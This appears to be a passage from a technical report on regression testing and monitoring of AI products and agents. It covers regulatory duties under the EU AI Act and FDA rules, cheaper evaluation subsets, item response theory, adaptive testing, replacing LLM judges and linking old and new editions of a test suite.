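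The most important limit of monitoring is that it can detect a fault only after it has happened in live use, such as an assistant revealing one employee's salary to another. A regression test can catch the same fault before release if someone thought to test for it. Shadow runs offer some of the same protection for requests nobody predicted, if the team can recognise the bad answers.

### Baselines, thresholds and how often to check

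The most detailed public account of these difficulties is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST released in March 2026. It draws on excerpts from the 87 papers and on comments from three workshops, which had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. The team sorted this material into the six categories of monitoring and divided the problems into gaps (neglected subjects), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions.

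The problems in the table mostly concern whether a system still works as intended. The last column shows how repeated runs of a fixed suite could help with each.

| Problem | Type | What a fixed suite could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting baselines and alarm thresholds | Gap | A score at release, and the normal variation between runs of an unchanged version |
| Missing correct answers | Barrier | Known answers, but only for its own items |
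| Detecting drift and falling performance | Barrier | Evidence of changes in the system, but not in users' requests |
| Tracking performance over long periods | Barrier | A comparable series, if the items and scoring stay the same |
| Deciding how often to check | Open question | A natural minimum of one run after every change |

A live success rate of 88% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the rate could have been 93% or 85% when the product was working well. A threshold is also hard to set without knowing how much the rate normally varies. One participant asked about frequency, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether teams should run a new evaluation in response to events or on a schedule, and when they can stop.

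A team can choose a schedule by estimating how many requests a fault would affect before the next check. Suppose a fault damages 1% of 100,000 daily requests and any check would detect it. On average, it would affect 3,500 requests before discovery with weekly checks, 500 with daily checks, and 21 with hourly checks. Hourly checks might be worthwhile for payments but not for a tool that suggests titles for documents.

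The report documents problems and doesn't recommend solutions. Rao and colleagues worked from notes of anonymous comments, so they could identify what practitioners find difficult but not how common each difficulty is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and some tools have probably improved since then. Human factors, such as how people's behaviour changes as they use a system, came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers, which suggests that researchers have neglected the subject.

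### How teams evaluate agents in production

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied how developers evaluate agents. They interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in full or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on such agents. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with expert-labelled answers and four from existing material such as support tickets.

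The teams gave practical reasons for this. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team adapts its product so much for each client that it found a standard benchmark impractical. Some teams start with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then expand it with real interactions that experts have reviewed.

Of the 31 people who answered this question in Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% said that people check the agent's output, 52% said they used LLM judges and 42% said they used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues describe human checking as the main method, but respondents could choose several answers, so the 74% shows only how many use it. With so few responses, the 95% interval for that figure is about 57% to 86%. All questions were optional, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks.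 The researchers present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Developers designed many of these agents in ways that make human checking practical. About two-thirds take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half mainly serve a company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a day without supervision would need a different approach.

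The 15 teams without a benchmark would have trouble telling a change in how people use their system from a change in the system itself. A/B tests solve this problem for a team's own updates, because both groups of users send a similar mix of requests, but they don't solve it for a provider's unannounced updates. Most of the 20 teams used closed models from outside providers, and the interviews showed that new models could break existing workflows. One team kept an old model running alongside the new one for this reason. Even a small fixed suite would let such teams check a new model before moving their users to it.

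### What EU and US rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about card deliveries would probably not count as high-risk.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page gives the current text of the duty, which requires a provider to document a monitoring system that suits the technology and its risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and robustness. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The provider must also have a written monitoring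 plan.

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the main rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive purposes the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the delay covers both the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these rules apply.

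The amendment didn't postpone Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* page lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. The duty probably has little practical effect yet, because a provider can't evaluate continued compliance with requirements that don't apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, likewise says that the full regime for high-risk systems did not start in August.

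Repeated benchmark runs could supply some of the evidence Article 72 requires, since the article allows data from many sources and doesn't prescribe a method. They would be most useful for showing that accuracy has not fallen since release. But they would probably not be enough alone, because a fixed suite can't show how a hiring tool performs on the applications employers receive, or how it interacts with another company's screening software. The Commission's guidance may clarify how much live data a provider needs.

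Some updates also have legal consequences under the amended Act. With some exceptions, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A regression test could show how a new model affects the system, but a steady score wouldn't settle whether the design had changed significantly.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices plan some changes to AI software in advance. As Ropes & Gray (2024) explain, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the main parts:

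- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

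Fixed tests suit this arrangement much better than they suit Article 72, because validating a planned change is a form of regression testing. A plan might, for example, let a manufacturer retrain software that reads scans, as long as its accuracy on a locked set of scans then falls by no more than 1 point. If each update changed 10% of the results, the set would need about 7,840 scans to detect a 1-point drop reliably. The manufacturer would also have to avoid tuning its software to the locked set over many updates.

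Even with a well-designed test, a plan wouldn't cover every change. A manufacturer can describe its own retraining in advance, but it would struggle to describe an unannounced update by the provider of a general-purpose model. Passing the test also doesn't show how the updated software performs on a particular hospital's patients and scanners. The manufacturer would need data from live use to find that out.

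The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking views on topics including evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

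## Can a large suite be made cheap enough to run after every change?

A regression test needs hundreds or thousands of items to detect a small drop in quality, and each item is expensive to run on an agent. An agent that repairs a software fault may call its model dozens of times, compared with once for a multiple-choice question, and each call usually includes a record of everything the agent has done so far. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected API fees from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. A run of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. Single problems cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the software around it.

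At the median cost per run, 11 runs a day would total about $1,800. Running every problem five times to average out random variation would raise that to about $9,000.

A team can save money by running fewer items, reusing old results, or stopping some items early. Many methods for this predict the missing results from past ones, often with item response theory.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of systems together, from records of passes and failures. It comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a system with ability *θ* passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability:

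P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

The mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend uses the same relationship. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. For a system with an ability of 1, the formula gives:

| Item difficulty | Chance of a pass, *p* | Information, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.105 |

The model can correct for an unrepresentative choice of items. Suppose half of a suite's items have a difficulty of −1 and the other half 1, and a team runs only the easy half. If the system passes 73% of those, its ability is about 0. The formula then predicts that it would pass 27% of the hard items, and so 50% of the whole suite.

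The last column of the table shows how much information one result gives about the system's ability. An item is most informative when the system has a 50% chance of passing it. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 such items, the standard error is 0.2. If the system had an 88% chance of passing each item, the team would need about 240 items for the same precision.

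More elaborate versions allow for lucky guesses or give each item a discrimination value, which describes how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Others give each system several abilities, so an agent can be good at writing database queries and poor at explaining charts. All of them need past results to estimate the items' difficulty, a step called calibration.

### Random samples and the first small versions of HELM

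A random sample needs no calibration. If the analytics agent passes 70% of its 519 questions, the pass rate on a random 200 has a standard error of about 2.5 points as an estimate of the full score. If the team keeps the same sample to compare versions item by item, an unrepresentative draw will affect every run. On one benchmark in Ndzomga's study, random subsets of about 14 tasks produced rankings whose correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.59 to 0.91.

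HELM was expensive to run, so it was an early candidate for shrinking. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) used the published results of 37 models to simulate smaller versions of HELM. The ranking hardly changed when they kept a tenth of the examples in each scenario, and models still fell into roughly the same small groups when they kept one in 400. Dropping whole scenarios was riskier because the ranking depended heavily on which 16 scenarios HELM's designers had chosen.

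Even the full HELM suite could not reliably separate models with neighbouring ranks. HELM ranked models by the average share of rivals they beat, so the top two swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues left out a weaker third model.

The team proposed Flash-HELM, which spends more on models near the top:

1. Test a new model on a small sample and estimate its rank.
2. Stop if that rank is clearly too low to need more precision.
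3. Otherwise enlarge the sample and repeat, up to the full suite if necessary.

On seven newer models, this method cut the computation by up to 200 times and changed the ranks only slightly. The largest savings depend on accepting a rough rank for weak models. A product team would rarely save as much, because two successive versions of its product usually score close together.

### Subsets that stand for the whole suite

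A team with past results can use them to estimate the full score from a subset of the items. One method groups items that the same systems tend to pass or fail, runs one item from each group, and weights its result by the group's size. Another runs a random sample and uses a regression fitted to past results to predict the full score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a new model's score on the full benchmark from its results on 50 items. In one experiment, the new models resembled the ones used for calibration. In the other, they calibrated the methods on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

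| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Clusters with item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression did well on models similar to the earlier ones but very badly on better models. The corrected sample was the only method that beat plain random sampling on average in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on every item from earlier models' results, then uses the predictions only to adjust the sample's pass rate if the sample is easier or harder than the full suite. Suppose a system passes 70% of 100 items sampled from the 519. If its predicted pass rate is 74% on those items and 72% on the other 419, the sample is slightly easy, so the estimate falls to 68.4%.

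Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averages don't quite support this. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random items. Still, running more items is sometimes simpler than building a predictor. A product team runs the greatest risk of a wrong estimate when it replaces its model with a much better one. A prompt edit is closer to the experiment with similar models.

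Ndzomga's method for testing agents keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because results on those are the most informative. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks and saved a median of $94.50 per run on the 50 SWE-bench problems. The method failed on an eighth benchmark, which had only four tasks in that range.

In Ndzomga's tests, subsets preserved rankings better than scores. The best subsets explained 90% of the variance in full-suite scores when calibration included agents of every type, but only 65% when the new agent used an unfamiliar scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and keeps track of its work). The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Accurate rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a release gate with a fixed minimum depends on the score. Ndzomga recommends running the full suite at the start, when checking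 for drift, and after a large jump in capability.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and found that the value of extra tasks depends on what the evaluator is ranking. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of models alone had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, and even unlimited tasks of the same kind would have added at most 0.10, because different models do best with different scaffolds. A product team releases a fixed combination, so it largely avoids this problem unless it chooses a model using public results from another scaffold.

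The team can also divide a fixed budget unevenly between slices. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 5% of each slice of a large Chinese-language suite as a pilot, then spent more of the remaining budget on slices whose results varied more. A slice with a 50% pass rate would get about 3.6 times as many items as one of the same size and cost with a 98% pass rate. The method cut the cost of testing 304 models by 70%, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the full suite. Fang and colleagues describe it as a way to monitor models frequently, not as a replacement for comprehensive suites.

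### Reusing results and stopping early

Some questions have the same outcome in almost every run. A team can save money by caching these results, assuming the usual outcome and running only the other questions. She and Lin tried this on the analytics agent, rebuilding the cache every day from the past week's results. When caching ran 69% of the questions on average, its error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 points for a random sample of 67%.

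Rounding probably explains much of the error. A question that passes in 95% of runs counts as a certain pass, and many such questions together can push the score up. The bias is similar in every run, which would explain why caching ranked runs very well even though its scores were inaccurate. Even the strictest setting, which cached only questions with a constant result, had an error of 0.81 points, or about four questions, so some results that had seemed constant had probably changed.

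Old results can be useful even if they are incomplete. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models by the content of their stored answers, so the models need not have answered the same questions. A company whose benchmark has changed over the years probably has stored answers from different models to different questions.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within each task instead. It stops an agent partway and uses the steps so far, reference answers and other agents' records to predict whether the agent would have succeeded. This could save a lot on long tasks. However, a team should probably let an agent finish if the main risk is in its last action, such as issuing a refund.

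### Choosing each item from the last result

Adaptive testing chooses items while the test is running:

1. Assume an average ability and run an item of matching difficulty.
2. Update the ability estimate from the result.
3. Run the unused item that is most informative at the new estimate.
4. Repeat until a set number of items, or until the standard error is small enough.
5. Predict the results of the items not run, and combine them with the observed results into a full score.

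The last step is essential because a strong system gets hard items and a weak one gets easy items, so both may pass about half of their items.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared adaptive testing with random question selection on 22 datasets from HELM and related suites. Adaptive testing reached the same reliability with 53% fewer questions on average and up to 86% fewer. The test takers were simulated to follow the Rasch formula exactly, so the savings may be smaller for real systems.

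Calibration takes a lot of computation, because many systems have to answer every question before anyone knows how hard it is. Truong and colleagues reduced this by training a model to predict difficulty from a question's text. They call this amortised calibration, because the work of building the predictor is spread over all later questions. It fitted the data about as well as ordinary calibration. A product team could use it to place new questions on the difficulty scale immediately, but a question's text may not show that answering it depends on a slow or unreliable tool.

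The same study used ability scores to track GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety test. The March 2023 version scored 0.79, the June version 0.99, the November version 0.02 and the version numbered 0125 −0.63. The study dates version 0125 to January 2023 and describes an improvement followed by a decline, but OpenAI released that version in January 2024, so the scores fell over the last two updates. Version 0125 would have had only a 19% chance of passing a question that the March version had a 50% chance of passing.

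Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and needed only 30 to 89 items from each. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptively chosen items out of 5,600 estimated accuracy with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, another test of commonsense reasoning, the error was 4.8 points with 70 adaptive items and 4.9 with 100 random ones. Adaptive testing therefore needs far fewer items than the full benchmark, but the reduction relative to random sampling is much smaller.

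Calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error in estimated accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a random split of models. Errors of this size may be acceptable for sorting thousands of models, but they are too large for comparing product versions a point or two apart. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that new benchmarks may have no calibrated items and that safety-critical tasks may require full coverage.

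### The analytics agent at Meta

The strongest evidence for frequent testing comes from She and Lin's study at Meta, because it follows one product over time. They split the agent's 574 benchmark runs by date, using the 287 from the first 28 days to calibrate the methods and the 287 from the next 24 days to test them. Every run had covered the benchmark, so they could estimate each score from some of the questions and compare it with the real one. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

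| Questions run, out of 519 | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

To build the fixed subset of 200, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of two or three, and took the middle question from each. They weighted each result by the size of its group and combined the weighted average with a prediction from the Rasch model. The prediction added little, since the weighted average alone had an error of 1.43 points. More complicated methods that chose questions by clustering did worse than random sampling at this size, perhaps because versions of one agent produce fewer distinct patterns of results than a varied collection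 of models.

The best adaptive method had the lowest error at every size, but the team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions for simplicity, accepting an error about 0.4 points higher at 200 questions. With a fixed subset, everyone knows in advance which questions will run, and engineers can compare the same questions across versions to find out what broke. The team's software also runs questions in parallel, while an adaptive test runs them one at a time because each choice depends on the previous result. If each question took five minutes, 200 in sequence would take almost 17 hours, compared with three hours for the full suite. Choosing questions in batches would reduce the wait but make the test less adaptive.

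She and Lin then applied the subsets, without recalibration, to 299 runs of five other families of agents with different tools, models and software. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, almost the same as for the original agent, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. The fixed subset beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 sizes tested. The benefit varied by family, with 200 questions giving an error of 1.15 points in one, compared with 1.80 for random sampling, and about the same error as random sampling in another, which had only 12 runs. All the families answered the same 519 questions, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on another benchmark.

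Calibration needed little history. Subsets of 200 questions built from 14 runs on a single day had an error of 1.41 points. She and Lin suggest this was because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after a material change to the models, prompts, tools or execution software, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also advise running the full benchmark periodically and comparing its score with the subset's estimate.

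A team could follow this advice by running 200 questions after each of 11 daily changes and the full benchmark once a night. It would run 2,719 questions a day, 52% fewer than the 5,709 it would run by using the full benchmark after every change. If running time fell in proportion to the number of questions, each short run would take about 70 minutes.

### Missed regressions

A subset with an average error of 1.40 points may still miss a drop of 1.40 points. She and Lin measured agreement with the full score and the full ranking, and they say they did not measure missed regressions, false alarms or agreement with release decisions. If 10% of outcomes change between two versions, the paired test described earlier can reliably detect a drop of 3.9 points with 519 questions, but with 200 questions it needs a drop of 6.3 points. Choosing questions by difficulty may reduce the 6.3 points a little,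 but it can't reduce it much if a change breaks easy and hard questions alike.

High rank correlations can also be misleading. With 200 questions, the fixed subset's ranking of the original agent's test runs correlated at 0.97 with the full ranking. Within another family, with 51 runs, the correlation was only 0.51, worse than the 0.62 for random sampling, even though the subset's average error was just 1.67 points. The runs in that family probably had similar scores, so small errors were enough to reorder them. Successive versions of a product are likely to have similar scores too.

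The most efficient methods tend to skip the questions that matter most in a regression test. A question that earlier versions passed 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much information about ability as a question they passed half the time, so an adaptive test will usually leave it until last. Ndzomga's filter removes it, and a cache counts it as passed. But a failure on such a question is strong evidence that the latest change broke something. A fixed subset spread across all difficulty levels keeps some easy questions, but it can still miss a narrow fault. If a change breaks only three of the 519 questions, a random subset of 200 has a 23% chance of missing all three. The required cases in a release gate should therefore run every time, whatever a statistical model predicts.

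A subset also inherits the full suite's flaws. If the 519 questions have outdated answers or omit a common type of request, a subset that perfectly predicts the score on them will be just as misleading. Item response theory can help find some bad questions, such as those that strong systems fail more often than weak ones, but it can't identify what the suite omits.

Finally, a small subset is easier to overfit. When developers pick the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts, luck inflates its score by about 1.8 points on 519 questions and about 3 points on 200. Developers can use the other 319 questions as a hidden set to check for overfitting, if they see only the subset's results between full runs.

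## How can a suite be updated while its results stay comparable?

Replacing old items keeps a suite useful but makes its scores harder to compare. Suppose the analytics agent's score falls from 72% to 66% just after the team replaces a third of the suite's 519 questions. To find out whether the agent or the new questions caused the fall, the team needs to keep the rest of the test the same and make sure the old and new editions have something in common.

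### Recording and pinning

Pinning a component means fixing it at an exact version. A team can pin some parts of a test completely, but for others it can only record what it used.

| Part of the test | What to record or save | What may change anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, settings, date and time | The provider's servers, or the model behind the name |
| Prompt | Full text | Nothing |
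| Tools | Versions, and the replies they gave | Results from outside services |
| Data | A dated copy of the documents and databases | Nothing in the copy, but it becomes less like the live data |
| Grader | Answer key, judge model, judge's instructions | The judge model, if another company runs it |
| Software | Code version, libraries, hardware | The provider's hardware and software |

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the tested model did and how any LLM judge scored it, together with the model version, the provider, the code version and all settings. Without those details, nobody may be able to interpret the logs later. The network consists of government institutes, with members including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, and it completed this first practice document in July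 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

For example, *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI in teaching, stores the judge model, the versions of the scoring rubric and the code, and hashes of the configuration and the conversation with every new result. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Two runs with the same configuration hash therefore had the same recorded settings, although the provider may still have changed the model.

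The suite needs version numbers too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests semantic versioning, a three-part scheme from software engineering. In version 2.3.1, the 2 would change after a major redesign, the 3 after additions or adjustments, and the 1 after a bug fix. These numbers identify the version but don't show whether two scores are comparable. Correcting ten wrong answers in a key of 519 counts as a bug fix but could move the score by almost 2 points.

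The network's document covers automated tests of models but not agents or the construction of new tests, so a product team has to adapt it. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US government's draft guideline from January 2026, and takes three principles for designing a test from it: comparability, similarity to real use, and control of costs. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March and asked, among other things, which of the practices were established and which were only emerging. In early December, NIST's list of updates showed no final version. The newest entry was for a different draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until February 2027. For now, AI 800-2 is a voluntary draft, so a company can't treat it as a settled standard.

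### When the judge changes

The network's document separates how a system generates its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every system, but the conditions for generating answers can differ if the purpose of the test requires it. This distinction suits regression testing well, because the team must be free to change the product's prompt, model and settings while the grader, as part of the test, stays the same.

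But an LLM judge is itself a model that a provider can update or withdraw. If the team has saved the product's answers, it can replace the judge without losing its history:

1. While both judges are available, have each of them score the same saved answers from several versions of the product.
2. Read the answers on which they disagree, and compare both judges with human scores on a sample.
3. Recalculate the old versions' scores with the new judge, and use only those for later comparisons.

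For example, the old judge might pass 70% of the current version's answers, while the new judge passes 74% of the same answers and 73% of the next version's. A team that compared 73% with 70% would see a 3-point improvement, but the score fell by 1 point when the new judge graded both versions.

Subtracting 4 points from every new score would be quicker but less safe. The new judge may be more lenient only towards long answers, for example, and a later version of the product may write more of them. Re-scoring avoids this and costs far less than running the agent again. If the agent takes actions, such as issuing a refund, the saved record has to include them, because a judge can't score them from the final message alone.

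### Isolating repeated runs

Pinned software can still produce different results when other work on the same machine interferes. This matters most for speed, which many teams test along with quality. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, developed a procedure for measuring how long a user waits for the first token of a reply. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one type of graphics card, with six prompt lengths and eight levels of load. For each model and prompt length, they did the following:

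1. Start the server afresh, so that nothing remains in its memory from earlier tests.
2. Test each level of load in turn, from 5 to 1,000 simulated users, with five runs at each level and a 10-second pause between runs.
3. Begin every run with a 30-second warm-up, and ignore the measurements from it.
4. Shut the server down after those 40 runs.

Olympio and colleagues measured variation as the standard deviation of the five runs divided by their mean. It averaged 15.2% when tests ran at the same time, 10.8% when they ran in parallel batches, 8.3% when they ran one after another with pauses, and 2.2% under the full procedure. Of the 144 combinations of model, prompt length and load, 113 had variation below 3%, the threshold the team had set in advance.

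With five runs of each version, reducing the variation from 15.2% to 2.2% lowers the smallest slowdown a team could reliably detect from about 31% to about 4%. Without isolation, the team would need almost 50 times as many runs to get the same precision.

Olympio and colleagues applied the controls all at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. They also measured only speed. Isolation may do much less to reduce variation in the quality of answers, because much of that variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Isolated runs don't predict how fast a busy service will be, and Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 would not have appeared on a freshly started private server. A team therefore has reason to run both isolated tests, to compare its own versions, and tests that take the same route as customers' requests.

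### Ways to refresh the items

Designers have proposed four main ways to keep a suite's items from going stale.

| Design | Where new items come from | Main benefit | Main threat to comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement | Recent publications or events | Models can't have memorised the newest items | Each edition may differ in difficulty and subject |
| Generated variants | Templates, or a model that writes questions | New items are cheap | Versions tested on different items lose the benefit of pairing |
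| Secret test sets | Data that the organiser never publishes | The same items last longer | Leaks and wrong answers are hard for outsiders to notice |
| Live requests and past failures | The product's own users | Items match real use | Adding failures lowers the score even if the product has not changed |

LiveXiv, a benchmark from IBM, updates every month with charts, tables and questions from newly posted scientific papers, according to Brodsky in *Beyond the leaderboard*. LiveBench, which appeared in 2024, similarly uses recent maths competitions, papers and news articles, and scores answers without an LLM judge.

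The protection depends on whether the questions were written after the model was trained. A model that finished training in June can't have learned a question written in July, but its successor may have. An old edition that is a fair test of the first model can therefore be unfair when used on the second. A product that searches the web has a further advantage, because it may find the source paper during the test. Scientific charts are also unlike most customers' requests, so a product team would do better to copy the benchmark's update schedule than its questions.

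Computers can generate new items much faster than people can write them. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* proposes generating every test from scratch during evaluation, so that no model can have seen the exact items. The paper calls the remaining weaknesses of such tests tractable, but one of them is serious for regression testing. If the old and new versions of a product get different questions, the team can no longer compare them item by item, and the smallest drop it can reliably detect on 519 items rises from about 4 points to about 8. The team can avoid this by giving both versions the same new items, but then it has to rerun the old version each time.

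Generated questions also need correct answers. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had one model write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and another check them. A simple request for a question often produced something only loosely related to the chapter, so they reversed the usual order:

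1. The first model lists the chapter's main ideas and how they depend on each other.
2. It builds a solution, in which each step applies one of those ideas to an earlier result.
3. It writes a question that this solution answers.
4. The second model checks each step of the solution and confirms that the other options are wrong.
5. The first model repairs any faults, and the software discards questions that still fail after a set number of attempts.

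Checking a written solution step by step is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which makes errors in the answer key less likely. Experts checked a random 10% of the questions in each of three benchmarks and found wrong answers for 3% of the machine learning questions and none in the two finance sets. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two benchmarks that people wrote. However, the two models that wrote and checked the questions were also among the 12 tested, so the questions may favor them.

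Human checking is still the slow part, since the experts needed about 24 minutes per question. Checking all 519 new questions would take over 200 hours, and checking one in ten would take about 21. A team that regenerated its suite every month would have time only for the smaller check. It would also need a source of correct answers. A textbook can supply them for corporate finance, but not for a company's own refund policy or sales data.

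Secret test sets protect old items instead of replacing them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, keeps its data in a closed environment and runs volunteers' models on it. Organisations can submit a dataset with a task, or a model to test. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty of each score, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. AITE launched with three tasks and results from a single model. The tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period started in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page.

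AITE is too new to show whether secrecy keeps scores meaningful over the years. It also isn't meant for frequent use by one team, since models wait in a queue and NIST tests them as capacity allows. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Secrecy also doesn't prevent answers from becoming outdated or teams from tuning their systems to the scores.

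A company can keep its own test questions secret more easily, by showing them to only a few employees. But if it uses an outside model, every test run sends the questions to the model's provider. Whether the questions stay out of future training data then depends on the contract.

Items from live use match customers' questions more closely than the other three kinds do. Many teams, including the developers of the marketing assistant, add failures to their tests as they find them. Those failures should not count towards the overall score. If the analytics agent passes 363 of 519 questions (70%) and the team adds 50 requests that it has just failed, the score drops to 64% even though the agent has not changed.

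The agent can then seem to recover by chance. If it normally handles each of those 50 requests correctly 80% of the time, and the team happened to see it fail, about 40 will pass on the next run even if nobody changes the agent. The team should therefore rerun a failed request several times before adding it to the suite, and report results on past failures separately. For the overall score, it could add a random sample of recent requests, after removing personal details and having someone who knows the subject check the answers.

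### Linking old and new editions

The most reliable way to compare two editions of a suite is to run the same version of the product on both. If that version scores 72% on the old edition and 66% on the new one, the 6-point difference comes from the questions, apart from random variation. This works only if the team never changes the product and the suite at the same time, or can still run the old version. It may not be able to if the provider has withdrawn the model that version used.

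Anchor items, which stay unchanged from one edition to the next, offer another way. When the team replaced 173 of its 519 questions, the other 346 became anchors. Its results might look like this:

| Questions | Old version, old edition | New version, new edition |
|---|---|---|
| 346 anchors | 71% | 71% |
| 173 retired questions | 74% | – |
| 173 new questions | – | 56% |
| Whole edition | 72% | 66% |

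The agent does as well as before on the questions that both editions share. The 6-point fall comes entirely from the other third, where new questions with a 56% pass rate replaced old ones with a 74% pass rate. The score therefore probably fell because the new questions are harder, not because the agent got worse.

If 10% of the anchors changed outcome, the 95% interval for the change in the anchor score runs from a drop of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.3. A real drop of 6 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 2 points is quite possible. With only 50 anchors, the interval would extend almost 9 points each way, so the team couldn't rule out that the agent had become much worse.

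Harder questions don't affect all systems equally, so adding 6 points to every score on the new edition wouldn't make the two editions' scores comparable. If the questions within each group are about equally difficult, the Rasch model from item response theory predicts that a stronger agent that passed 90% of the retired questions would pass about 80% of the new ones. Its overall score would fall by only 3.3 points.

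To allow for this, testing organisations put both editions on one scale of difficulty. Each time they estimate difficulties, the zero point is arbitrary, and the anchors show how far it has moved:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item in the new edition from the results of several systems.
2. Find the anchors' average difficulty in the old estimates and in the new ones.
3. Add the difference to all the new difficulties and abilities.

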